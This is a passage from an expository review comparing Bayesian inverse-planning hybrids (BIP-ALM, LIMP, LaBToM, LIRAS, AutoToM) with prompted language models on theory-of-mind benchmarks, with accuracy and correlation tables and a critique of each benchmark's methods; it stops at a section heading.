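In a belief question, both hypotheses have the same goal and the same reconstructed history, so the earlier steps cancel out and the answer depends mostly on the last action. In one example, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that does not contain a water glass. The model estimates that this action is 1.82 times as likely if she thinks there is a glass inside as if she does not. With equal priors, that gives a posterior of 0.65. In another example, Karen opens an oven that holds a plate and closes it again. Over those two steps, the likelihood ratio in favour of her wanting salmon instead of the plate is 1.32, which gives a posterior of 0.57. Both answers are right but not confident,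 and accuracy counts them the same as confident right answers.

BIP-ALM needs a special rule for the belief that something is *not* in a certain place. It removes each possible place in turn from Elizabeth's list and checks how likely her action would be without it. If removing the microwave makes her action least likely, the system concludes that she thinks the glass is in the microwave. This works for MMToM-QA because its belief questions all ask whether an object is in a given container.

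Before the test, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model to predict the person's next action, using 20,000 samples from the 1,000 training videos. The training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor and included no questions or answers.

### BIP-ALM against GPT-4 and GPT-4V

The table gives accuracy in per cent. GPT-4 received only the text, while the other systems also received the video. LLaVA is a small open model that accepts images. The BIP-ALM columns show results with LLaMA 2 before and after fine-tuning.

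| Question type | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4V | LLaVA | BIP-ALM, untuned | BIP-ALM, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: the object is in the container she is about to open | 96 | 97 | 94 | 46 | 56 | 88 |
| Belief: the object is not in it (like Jennifer's) | 97 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 46 | 68 |
| Belief: she passed a container without checking it | 100 | 77 | 59 | 69 | 96 | 85 |
| Goal: she nears a container with an object she has not seen | 90 | 48 | 56 | 65 | 67 | 63 |
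| Goal: the question says she thinks the object is not there | 92 | 43 | 27 | 23 | 48 | 77 |
| Goal: she opens a container and takes nothing (like Mary's) | 83 | 3 | 4 | 40 | 29 | 72 |
| Goal: her path leads to a more distant container | 89 | 43 | 52 | 48 | 69 | 80 |
| All questions | 93.0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 43.5 | 59.7 | 76.7 |

Two other video models, InstructBLIP and Video-LLaMA 2, scored 46.7% and 40.2%. All these prompted models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. By 2026, Yi and colleagues had found that a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% on the belief questions and 52% on the goal questions.

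GPT-4V probably scored 94% and 13% in the first two rows because it answered both sets of questions from what the container really holds. On questions like Mary's, it nearly always chose the object the person had just left behind. Jin and colleagues suspect that it took the goal to be something inside the container the person had opened.

BIP-ALM had better visual information than GPT-4V, but this does not explain its whole lead. With text alone, the tuned version with GPT-J scored 71.7%, compared with 48.0% for GPT-4.

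Jin and colleagues stress that BIP-ALM, with a much smaller language model, beats GPT-4 even without fine-tuning, but this holds only when GPT-4's prompt contains no worked examples. With two examples, GPT-4 reached 66.2% on the text, while the untuned versions of BIP-ALM reached 61.0% and 60.5%. Even with the examples, GPT-4 scored zero on questions like Mary's.

Fine-tuning accounts for 17 of the 33 points by which BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 beat GPT-4V. On questions like Mary's, the untuned version also scored well below chance, so explicit inference alone did not prevent the error. An untuned language model apparently does not rate it as unlikely that someone who wants crisps would close a cabinet that contains them. Fine-tuning on 20,000 samples of the simulated people's behavior raised the score on these questions from 29% to 72%.

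### A small model that steers a large one

A larger language model should know more about how people behave, but it is expensive to fine-tune. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, found a way round this. Their Scalable Bayesian Planner keeps BIP-ALM's symbols and its inference, but gets the likelihoods from three language models: a large one, a small one, and a fine-tuned copy of the small one. It combines their probabilities for each action:

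P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, tuned(action) / P_small, untuned(action)

The fraction measures how much fine-tuning changed the small model's probability for an action, and the method multiplies the large model's probability by that fraction. In an example with made-up numbers, Mary has opened the cabinet and the hypothesis is that she wants crisps. The large model gives a probability of 0.6 to closing the cabinet and 0.4 to taking the crisps. The small model gives 0.5 to each before fine-tuning, and 0.1 and 0.9 after it. The fractions are therefore 0.2 and 1.8, and multiplying by them gives 0.12 and 0.72. Dividing each product by their sum gives final probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86. Closing the cabinet is now unlikely for someone who wants crisps, so if Mary closes it, the system infers that she wants something else.

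The fine-tuning again used 20,000 samples, drawn from the MMToM-QA training videos and further simulations. The next table shows accuracy in per cent when different versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 supply the likelihoods.

| Source of the likelihoods | Questions like Mary's | All |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untuned | 22.7 | 65.2 |
| 8 billion, tuned | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| 70 billion, untuned | 16.0 | 66.6 |
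| 70 billion, tuned directly | 29.3 | 71.9 |
| 70 billion, steered by the tuned 8 billion | 70.7 | 79.4 |
| 405 billion, untuned | 21.3 | 69.4 |
| 405 billion, steered by the tuned 8 billion | 76.5 | 81.3 |

Size alone helps little. The untuned model with 405 billion parameters scores only 4 points higher than the one with 8 billion, and it does just as badly on questions like Mary's. Steering adds 12 points to the largest model, and about two thirds of that gain comes from those questions. Most of the accuracy comes from the small tuned model, which reaches 75.7% on its own.

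Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues report that their new system scores 81.3%, 4.6 points above BIP-ALM's 76.7%. Their figure gives equal weight to each of the seven question types, while BIP-ALM's gives equal weight to each question. With every question weighted equally, the new system scores about 82%, so the gain is slightly larger than reported.

They also tested two reasoning models from early 2025 on the text alone. DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini 55.6%, compared with 77.8% for the Scalable Bayesian Planner and 82.5% for people. Neither reasoning model had seen the training samples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of inverse planning. Their errors were more evenly spread across question types than GPT-4's. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 50% and 48% on false-belief questions, compared with 12% for GPT-4, and 45% and 39% on questions like Mary's, compared with 3%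 for GPT-4.

The planner did almost as well, at about 80%, in five settings that were not in its training data, including ancient Egypt and outer space. However, the researchers made these settings by renaming things in the original apartments. A book became a papyrus scroll and a salmon became a replicated fish, but people still searched containers for objects in the same way. The result shows that the system can handle unfamiliar words, which is much easier than handling unfamiliar behaviour.

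### Two people in one home

When a second person is in the home, the same action can have several explanations. If Alice puts Bob's book away, she may be tidying up for him or hiding it from him. MuMA-ToM covers 225 such interactions, 150 of them with conversation. It has 900 questions with three options each, so guessing scores 33%. The videos last about 36 seconds on average, and the texts are short. Part of each story appears only in the video and part only in the text, so a system has to combine the two.

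A third of the questions concern beliefs about the physical world. In one example, John asks where the beer is, Mary says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. If Mary was trying to hinder him, where is she *least* likely to have thought the beer was? The answer is the coffee table, since she must have meant to send him to the wrong place.

Another third of the questions ask about social goals: whether one person is helping the other, hindering the other or acting independently. For example, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, but it is not there. If she knows what is in the cabinet, she is trying to hinder him.

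The remaining questions ask what one person thinks the other wants. In one example, David puts a book on the desk, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. The right answer is that she thought he wanted it on the coffee table and was helping him. The two wrong answers contradict themselves, so a careful reader could rule them out without seeing what David did. In one, Sarah thinks David wants the book on the desk and moves it away to help him. In the other, she thinks he wants it on the coffee table and moves it there to hinder him.

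Each question specifies part of the person's mental state, because the story alone would often leave several answers open. The correct answer follows from those assumptions and from where things really are, and it may differ from the intention that the simulator gave the person. For example, if the simulated Jessica made an honest mistake, she would still count as hindering Kevin when the question's premise is that she knew what was in the cabinet.

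Eighteen people answered 90 of the questions, three people to each, and got 93.5% right.

### How LIMP works

BIP-ALM infers one person's goals and beliefs, and on MuMA-ToM it did no better than chance. Shi and colleagues designed LIMP for scenes with two people and replaced BIP-ALM's symbols with ordinary language.

Gemini 1.5 Pro lists what each person does in the video. When it cannot identify what someone picked up, it is instructed to write "some object". GPT-4o then fills in the missing objects from the text, which raised the accuracy of the action lists from 54.4% to 86.6%. GPT-4o also infers where things were at the start. For example, if Alice took a carrot out of the fridge, the carrot must have been in the fridge.

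GPT-4o then turns each answer into a hypothesis with three parts: what the person believes about the world, whether she wants to help or hinder, and what she thinks the other person wants. For each of her actions and remarks, GPT-4o reads the hypothesis and what happened earlier, and judges whether the action or remark is likely or unlikely. LIMP takes the probability that GPT-4o gives to the answer "likely" and multiplies these numbers:

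P(hypothesis | events) ∝ P(hypothesis) × product of P("likely") over all the person's actions and remarks

Suppose a woman has just put a potato in the fridge and tells a man that she found a potato there. GPT-4o assigns this remark a low probability if she wants to hinder him, which lowers the probability that she does.

These numbers are not strictly likelihoods. The probabilities of all the things a person could do next should add up to 1, but GPT-4o can rate ten different actions "likely" at once. Bayes' rule penalises a vague hypothesis that fits almost any behaviour, because it has to spread its probability over many actions, but LIMP does not apply this penalty. Shi and colleagues used the workaround because GPT-4o does not provide the probability it assigns to an arbitrary sentence.

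The scores on MuMA-ToM, in per cent, include two prompted models from 2024 that are now several generations old:

| Method | Belief | Social goal | Belief about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| LIMP with Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8 | 23.4 | 37.7 | 33.0 |
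| Scalable Bayesian Planner | 94.0 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 75.3 |

The prompted models had particular trouble with deception. In one case, Jessica sends Michael to a fridge that she knows contains no beer. Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that she was helping, because she had answered his question. Asking the models to think step by step did not significantly improve their scores, and GPT-4o's fell to 45.2%.

LIMP tests explicit inference better than BIP-ALM does, because Shi and colleagues also measured its language model, GPT-4o, without the inference. GPT-4o scored only 53.2% even with a correct list of everyone's actions, so poor vision was not its main problem. Inverse planning added about 21 points to the 55.3% that LIMP scored without it, using the same language model and no training.

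Shi and colleagues' explanation is that a language model can easily write a lie for a character who wants to mislead someone, but has more difficulty recognising that a character is lying. Inverse planning replaces the recognition task with the easier writing task. Another explanation is that LIMP breaks a hard question into many easy ones, which might help even without Bayes' rule. A fair test would have GPT-4o go through the same three hypotheses event by event and then choose one itself, but Shi and colleagues did not report such a test.

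LIMP's performance depends heavily on the language model it uses. With Llama 3.1 8B judging the actions, it scored no better than chance, apparently because the small model did not interpret hindering correctly. CLIPS did well with the much older Curie because its planner worked out what people would do. LIMP has no planner, so the language model has to predict this itself.

Mistakes in the first step can also cause errors in later steps. For one video, Gemini 1.5 Pro incorrectly described Michael taking wine from a bathroom cabinet. LIMP therefore inferred that the wine was there and classified Sarah's misleading directions as honest.

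### What the systems got by hand

In both question sets, each answer option is a hypothesis, so models don't have to generate their own. This helps hybrids and prompted models alike, but it hides a weakness of explicit inference, which cannot find a goal that is missing from its list. A helper in a real kitchen would have no answer options to supply that list.

Zhang and colleagues, who built AutoToM, point out that both BIP-ALM and LIMP require researchers to specify by hand how the person's mind works. For BIP-ALM, the researchers decided that a goal is an object to find and that a belief concerns where it is. They also used the simulator's records of each object's outline and the person's posture, so BIP-ALM did not have to recognise anything in the video, whereas GPT-4V received only eight frames.

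LIMP works from the raw video and needs no training, but its instructions contain knowledge of the simulator. They list the possible actions (walking, grabbing, opening, closing and putting something down) and include a hint that a moving arm probably means someone is opening a container or picking something up.

The simulated people in MMToM-QA plan much as BIP-ALM assumes. The same planner produced the test videos, the answer key and the training samples, so BIP-ALM's fine-tuned language model learned to predict the process that generated the test. This gives BIP-ALM a large advantage over GPT-4V, and its score of 76.7% is a poor guide to how it would do with people who search differently.

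Jin and colleagues addressed this worry with a second test. Three people unfamiliar with the system controlled the figure in two new apartments and looked for objects that the researchers had assigned. On 120 questions about these videos, BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 scored 77.0% and GPT-4V scored 48.9%, so BIP-ALM had learned more than the planner's quirks. Still, three people are a small sample, and their assigned goals gave them less freedom than people have at home, where they can change their minds or look for two things at once.

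In MuMA-ToM, the simulated people choose their actions by tree search, trying out many possible sequences of steps. Shi and colleagues took the method for combining actions and speech from *GOMA* (2024), a study of helpers that talk to the people they assist. A person who is unsure where something is will ask the other about it if they are in the same room. A helpful person replies with what she believes, while one who wants to hinder says something that contradicts her belief. GPT-4o then makes the sentences sound natural.

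LIMP did not learn from these simulations, so it lacks BIP-ALM's main advantage. But its hypotheses use the same categories as the simulator, where a character who is trying to hinder another always lies when asked. Real people also mislead by leaving things out, or lie to spare someone's feelings. MuMA-ToM has no videos in which real people control the characters, so LIMP's 76.6% accuracy applies only to characters that follow the simulator's rules.

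## Matching people's degrees of confidence: LaBToM and LIRAS

A multiple-choice test shows whether a system picks the right answer, but a helper also needs to know how sure to be. A helper that is 95% sure Ana wants the mug can fetch it, but one that is only 55% sure should probably wait or ask. Several studies therefore have people rate how likely each goal or belief is, and correlate a system's probabilities with the average ratings.

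People's ratings serve as a substitute for the correct probabilities, which are hard to determine. If Ana takes one step towards the cupboard but turns out to want the apple, 0.881 could still be the right probability for the mug, because one step is weak evidence and sometimes misleads. To check such a number directly, a researcher would have to count how often things rated at about 0.9 turned out to be true across hundreds of similar scenes, but these experiments have only a few dozen scenes each.

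People can also agree with one another and be wrong. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people animations of two shapes that push objects around and help or obstruct each other. Twenty people judged each of 100 animations. The average goal judgments of two random halves of the judges correlated at 0.92, but people identified the true goal only 78% of the time. A system that matched their judgments perfectly would repeat all their shared mistakes, and a more accurate system would lose correlation on the scenes that people get wrong.

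A high correlation also doesn't show how a system reached its answers. In the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, a heuristic that used only the dot's last movement had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings. Correlations are more informative when simpler methods match the ratings less well on the same scenes, and when nobody has tuned the system to those ratings.

### What the player might believe

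*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) studies how people judge statements about someone else's beliefs and presents LaBToM, a hybrid built to predict those judgments. The study again uses Doors, Keys and Gems, but with one player and no assistant. The maze has two or three boxes that may each contain a key, and neither the player nor the people watching can see inside a box until the player opens it.

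In one scenario, the player walks away from box 3, and people watching think she probably believes it is empty. When she opens box 2, finds nothing and walks back towards box 3, they doubt that she still believes this. They also become less sure that she believed it at the start, but this rating falls less, because she may simply have thought box 2 was more promising.

The statements came from 42 people who watched such animations and described the player's beliefs in their own words. After the researchers removed unsuitable statements, 241 about current beliefs and 228 about initial beliefs remained. For each of the 20 scenarios, they chose five statements of each kind, three written for that scenario and two that were written for other scenarios and did not fit it. Another 198 people rated the chosen statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

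### How LaBToM scores a statement

LaBToM uses separate sets of probabilities for the player's uncertainty and the observer's uncertainty. For example, when an observer evaluates the statement "The player thinks the key might be in box 3", the player is unsure where the key is, and the observer is unsure what the player thinks.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, first translates the sentence into a formula built from words such as "believes", "might" and "knows". Fixed definitions then turn the formula into a condition on the player's own probabilities:

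P_player(key in box 3) ≥ 0.20

The threshold is 0.20 for "might", 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". "Knows" means the player believes something and it is true.

The translation works because the formulas resemble English. Given 36 examples and a grammar that blocks malformed output, Llama 3.1 8B got the meaning right for 91% of the statements tested. When it had to write the probability comparisons itself, accuracy was 42%, even with a grammar.

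Next, LaBToM infers what the player believes. If one key is hidden in one of three boxes, there are three possible arrangements. LaBToM divides the player's probability into three equal parts and enumerates every way of distributing them over the arrangements. She can be certain of one box (three ways), think one box twice as likely as another and rule out the third (six ways), or consider all three equally likely (one way), which makes ten possible beliefs. If she might want any of four gems, there are 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 combinations of goal, arrangement and belief. The largest puzzle has 5,940 combinations.

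For each combination, a planner calculates how likely the player's moves are. It averages the cost of reaching the gem over the arrangements she considers possible, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. When she opens a box, LaBToM removes from her belief every arrangement that contradicts what she finds.

The last step is the score:

score = P(evidence | statement true) / [P(evidence | statement true) + P(evidence | statement false)]

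Here the evidence is everything the observer has seen. Suppose the player walks away from box 3. The statement with "might" is true under the six beliefs that put at least one part of her probability on box 3, and false under the other four. If her moves have an average probability of 0.2 under the six and 0.6 under the four (made-up numbers), the score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

Treating all ten beliefs as equally likely beforehand would give the statement starting odds of six to four in its favor, and the result would be 0.33. Ying and colleagues instead assume that people start at even odds and change their rating only when they have evidence. With correct translations, this assumption raised the correlation for initial beliefs from 0.71 to 0.80 and made almost no difference for current ones.

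LaBToM distinguishes fewer degrees of confidence than its thresholds suggest. Because it divides the player's belief into three equal parts, her probability for any claim starts at 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and can also become 1/2 once she has ruled something out. The thresholds for "likely", "believes" and "must" are all above 2/3, so all three require her to be certain. LaBToM can therefore distinguish them from "might", but not from one another.

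### LaBToM against GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro

The prompted models received the same instructions as the human raters, an image or video of the scene, and a description of what the player did. The simplest description was a list of her moves. A fuller narrative also mentioned which gems were behind doors and which boxes she walked towards or past. Some prompts added people's ratings of the four other statements about the scene. The table gives correlations with the average human rating.

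| Method | All statements | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM, player heads straight for the gem | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM, player knows where every key is | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o: image, narrative, other ratings | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o: image, narrative | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o: image, list of moves | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
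| Gemini 1.5 Pro: video, narrative, other ratings | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The cut-down versions of LaBToM show that it needs to model both planning and false beliefs. If the model assumes that the player never makes a detour for a key, it can infer little from her route to a box about what she expected to find there. Most statements about her uncertainty make no sense if the model assumes she always knows where the keys are.

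GPT-4o's main weakness was in accounting for evidence against a statement. It gave ratings of 0.8 or more to many claims that people found quite unlikely. It did much better when given the narrative, which suggests that it had trouble using an image and a list of moves to work out what the player was walking towards.

The researchers fitted LaBToM's thresholds and its rationality parameter β to the same ratings they used to test it. This gave the model only a small advantage. When they searched for the thresholds that matched the ratings worst, the correlation was still 0.71.

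Another test, which required no ratings, compared the score of each of the 469 statements in the scenario it was written for with its score in others that had the same map. LaBToM scored 71% of statements about current beliefs and 70% of those about initial beliefs higher in their original scenario, compared with 59% and 38% for GPT-4o. Ties counted as failures, so guessing would not necessarily give 50%.

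GPT-4o did worse at this game with a symbolic map than with a picture, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had suggested that a strong language model might do much better. When Ying and colleagues replaced the image with a symbolic description and kept the narrative and the other ratings, GPT-4o's correlations fell to 0.32 for current beliefs and 0.20 for initial ones. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so the result may not hold for models that can work through a long formal description step by step.

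LaBToM and the raters disagreed about what the player initially knew. LaBToM counts any true belief as knowledge, but people seem to think that a player can't know what is in a box before she has looked, even if she walks towards it confidently. LaBToM's correlation with the raters on these claims was only 0.31, even with correct translations, while GPT-4o, given the image and the narrative, reached 0.51.

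In another scenario, the order in which the player searched the boxes implied that she had not thought box 2 was the most likely place for a red key. LaBToM gave a score of zero to the claim that she had, while people's ratings of that claim went up. Ying and colleagues attribute this difference to the limits of human reasoning. If they are right, LaBToM's correct answer lowered its correlation with people's ratings.

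### NIPE turns a story into a planning problem

In LaBToM, researchers supplied the rules and the map, and the language model only translated sentences. An earlier paper, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023), gave the language model more to do. Its 18 short stories describe a game show in which Alice tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. GPT-3.5 translates each story into code describing where things are, which keys open which doors, and what Alice did. The system then generates a map that fits the description and does ordinary inverse planning on it.

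In one story, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver one is 3 steps south and the bronze one is 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. NIPE's prior favours nearer trophies, so bronze starts as the least likely, but by the fourth step she has walked past the silver. NIPE and the human raters chose bronze, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose silver.

Across all the stories, NIPE's posteriors had a correlation of 0.927 with the average ratings of 46 participants, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4 and 0.100 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did well on the simpler stories, but its correlation was near zero when the rules said that a key opens only doors of a *different* colour. GPT-3.5's correlation on those stories was negative, as if it were applying the usual rule. NIPE used GPT-3.5, the weaker model, but did not have this problem because the translated rule is part of the planning problem. However,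 the prompted models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and the researchers left testing them with such reasoning for later work.

### LIRAS adds pictures

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to animations and introduced a system called LIRAS. LIRAS uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small language model that can also read images.

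Gemini first reads the instructions and writes the rules of the world in PDDL, a standard programming language for planning problems. The rules list the kinds of object, the possible actions and what each action changes. If keys are reusable, for example, unlocking a door should leave the key in the player's hand. Gemini then describes which goals the person might have, what she can't see, and how hard different kinds of terrain might be for her to cross. It also reads each frame of the animation, one grid cell at a time, and LIRAS works out the actions from the changes between frames.

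A Bayesian engine then performs inverse planning over every combination of goal, reward, cost and initial belief. The likelihoods come from planning costs rather than from a language model, as they do in BIP-ALM and LIMP. LIRAS is therefore closer to the original form of inverse planning, except that a language model writes the model of the world and the person.

The researchers tested LIRAS on the 78 food-truck scenes of Baker and colleagues and on 47 scenes in which an astronaut crosses alien terrain and may pick up packages on the way. In the astronaut scenes, people had judged how much he valued the packages and how hard each terrain was for him to cross. The other scenes came from five versions of Doors, Keys and Gems: 32 with the usual rules, 16 for each of three rule changes, and 30 with two players. The researchers recruited 100 new participants for these scenes, 20 per version.

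The researchers compared LIRAS with three prompted models that reasoned step by step, and averaged each model's answers over three runs. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, was the strongest. In the "no engine" variant, Gemini wrote the same symbolic description as in LIRAS but then estimated the probabilities itself. The last column gives the correlation between two random halves of the human participants, where the researchers had individual ratings.

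| Judgment | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 | LIRAS, no engine | LIRAS | Halves of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 | – |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 | – |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 | – |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 | – |
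| Gems: usual rules | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gems: key opens another colour | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Gems: two players | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.77 | – |

LIRAS averages 0.77 and o3 0.63, but the gap comes entirely from four rows: the two for the food trucks, the value of the packages, and reusable keys. On the other five, o3 averages 0.77 and LIRAS 0.76. o3 had no trouble with the rule that GPT-4 failed on in the NIPE stories, where keys open doors of another colour. So by early 2025 a prompted reasoning model could match a hybrid on about half of these judgments, but its scores varied much more from row to row.

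One maze shows how the prompted models went wrong when keys were reusable. The player walks up and then turns right. Under the usual rules, people think she wants gem B, since for any other gem she would have gone for the nearer blue keys on the left. If keys are reusable, the single blue key at the top right opens both doors on the way to gem A, and people find A and B about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, but the prompted models all still favoured B.

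The food-truck rows can be compared with the scores of the hand-built 2017 model by Baker and colleagues, which were 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires on 73 of the 78 scenes. LIRAS matches that model on beliefs and falls clearly short on desires, but LIRAS did not need people to write a food-truck model for it.

Ying and colleagues take the correlation between halves of the participants as roughly the highest score a model could reach, and note that LIRAS comes close to it. This estimate is too low because the models had to match the average of the whole group, which is less noisy than the average of a half containing at most ten people. If the halves correlate at r, a model without error could reach √(2r / (1 + r)). For the values in the table, this is between 0.92 and 0.94, so LIRAS and o3 both have room to improve.

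### The same description without the engine

The "no engine" column is the most important for judging explicit inference because only the last step differed. Gemini had the symbolic description that LIRAS uses, so any mistakes in reading the images or the rules were much the same for both. Without the Bayesian engine, the average correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.24, and Ying and colleagues conclude that this variant did no better than Gemini without a symbolic description.

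That holds best for the food trucks and the astronaut, where the average was 0.09 with or without the description. In the gem puzzles, the description seemed to help in some versions, most clearly with two players, where the correlation was 0.53 with it and 0.11 without it. With keys that open another colour, the correlation was −0.11 with the description and 0.12 without it. The confidence intervals are wide, but in every row LIRAS with its engine scored higher than the variant without it.

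This control was missing from the comparison between CLIPS and GPT-4V, and its result supports explicit inference more directly than any result with CLIPS or BIP-ALM. Even with a correct list of facts, Gemini must still compare the costs of many routes to judge how much more likely one is than another. In the PDDL-Mind test, by contrast, which used multiple-choice stories, a correct record of events was enough for most questions.

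The result applies to one small model. The researchers did not give the symbolic description to o3, the model most likely to be able to use it. They also describe the variant as answering directly, whereas the unaided Gemini reasoned step by step first, and this difference may have lowered the variant's performance. The experiment shows that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not replace the engine, but it does not show whether a reasoning model could.

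The comparison between LIRAS and o3 is less controlled, because LIRAS read each grid cell separately while o3 had to interpret whole frames. The other prompted models had trouble reading the animations. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o described them so poorly that the researchers abandoned a comparison with AutoToM, which accepts only text.

LIRAS also had some help from its prompt. The researchers used the same prompt for every task, but its worked example contains the main elements of the food-truck and astronaut scenes: objects hidden in boxes, terrain that blocks the view, and terrain that varies in how hard it is to cross. The instructions for all the methods listed the possible actions and the size of the grid.

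### Filling in what the instructions leave out

LIRAS needs the rules spelled out, even that people cannot walk through buildings. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) tried to supply such background knowledge automatically. People were given stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons, and estimated from the results of a few matches how strong each athlete was, how much effort or accuracy they showed on the day, and who would win next. The method is close to that of LIRAS, although the questions are not about goals or beliefs.

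The language model, Llama 3.1 70B, translates the match results and the questions into code. It then adds background knowledge that the story leaves out, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and writes it as a probabilistic program. A standard algorithm runs the program many times and keeps the runs that agree with the known results. For a story in which someone had an energy drink, Llama's program multiplies that person's pulling strength by 1.3.

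The 78 participants in the first experiment were told how strength and effort determine the result, while the 80 in the second were told only the names of these factors. In both experiments, the programs' estimates generally matched people's about as closely as the estimates of one half of the participants matched those of the other half. The programs matched people's estimates more closely than Llama alone did for canoe races, and about equally closely for the biathlon. In the third experiment, 20 people judged nine stories to which other participants had added details such as injuries, and the programs had their largest lead over Llama alone.

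Wong and colleagues noticed that Llama on its own tended to overreact to surprising results. If a fast athlete lost once to a slow one, it often reversed its ranking of the two, even when all the other results favored the fast athlete. The program treats strength as constant and effort as variable, so it can attribute a single upset to low effort. But the programs often failed to carry an injury over to later matches until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for "before" and "after".

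Both conditions used Llama as the backbone, so this comparison isolates the programs' contribution better than the one between LIRAS and o3. It did not include reasoning models, which Wong and colleagues expect would make better estimates by themselves and also write better programs. They do not predict which effect would be larger.

### Reasoning models and the middle of the scale

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, did test reasoning models, but on inferences about everyday events rather than theory of mind. Their test, ProbCOPA, has 210 items. One states that there was a drought in a region, and the task is to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the crops perished as a result. Another is about how likely it is that the water became contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item. When new participants rated 30 of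 the items, their average ratings ranked the items in almost the same order as the original ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

The researchers asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate each item 30 times. The models' ratings largely matched people's for what was very likely or very unlikely. But the models rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale, and their ratings matched people's worst on the items that people placed there. GPT-5 showed this tendency least. Raising reasoning effort from low to high did not significantly change any model's median rating on the 30 items where the researchers compared the two.

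The models' answers also varied much less than people's, but this is weaker evidence of a difference. The thirty people had different backgrounds, and one person answering the same question thirty times would probably vary less too. The models' avoidance of middle probabilities matters more for a helper, because a request with two plausible meanings calls for a probability near 50%. ProbCOPA does not show whether the same models would be overconfident about a person's goals after watching her act.

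## AutoToM and the first reasoning models

Each hybrid so far works in only one kind of scene. BIP-ALM and LIMP are limited to people handling objects in a home, LaBToM to mazes, and LIRAS, which writes its own model, to grid worlds. AutoToM, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, takes a story as ordinary text and chooses a model to fit the question. They compared it with three of the earliest reasoning models and with its backbone, GPT-4o.

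### From a story to a model

AutoToM first has the backbone sort the story into a timeline. Each entry, or timestep, records the state of the world and what the person did or said. The backbone also identifies whose mind the question is about and what differs between the answer options, such as a belief or a goal. If the question begins "If Mark has been trying to get a salmon", AutoToM records that condition as a fact.

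Next, the backbone proposes the smallest model that might answer the question, covering only the last timestep. The model can include the state of the world, what the person observed, what she believes, what she does and what she wants. In a story with several people, her belief may also be about someone else's mind. There are 30 possible combinations of these parts for one timestep, 900 for two and 27,000 for three. That is too many to try, so AutoToM enlarges the model one piece at a time.

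The backbone then proposes a few hypotheses for each hidden variable, and AutoToM drops the ones that clearly don't fit. If Mark is in the kitchen, for example, he is unlikely to have observed something in the bedroom. For the hypotheses that remain, the backbone estimates a set of local probabilities, each of which links a variable only to the ones that directly affect it. In a model with all five variables, AutoToM combines them like this:

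P(belief, goal | events) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(goal) × Σ P(belief | observation, earlier belief) × P(observation | state)

The sum runs over the things the person might have observed. AutoToM gets each local probability much as LIMP does, by describing the situation to the backbone and asking whether a statement about it is likely or unlikely, so its numbers, like LIMP's, are not strictly likelihoods.

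AutoToM is less automatic than its name suggests, because its prompts give the backbone model a good deal of hand-written advice. One prompt includes the advice that a person who wants to hinder someone is likely to say something different from what she believes, which is also the rule the simulated people in MuMA-ToM follow. Another includes a reminder that a treasure chest and a container are different objects, which looks like a fix for a particular set of test stories.

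### Noor's oat milk

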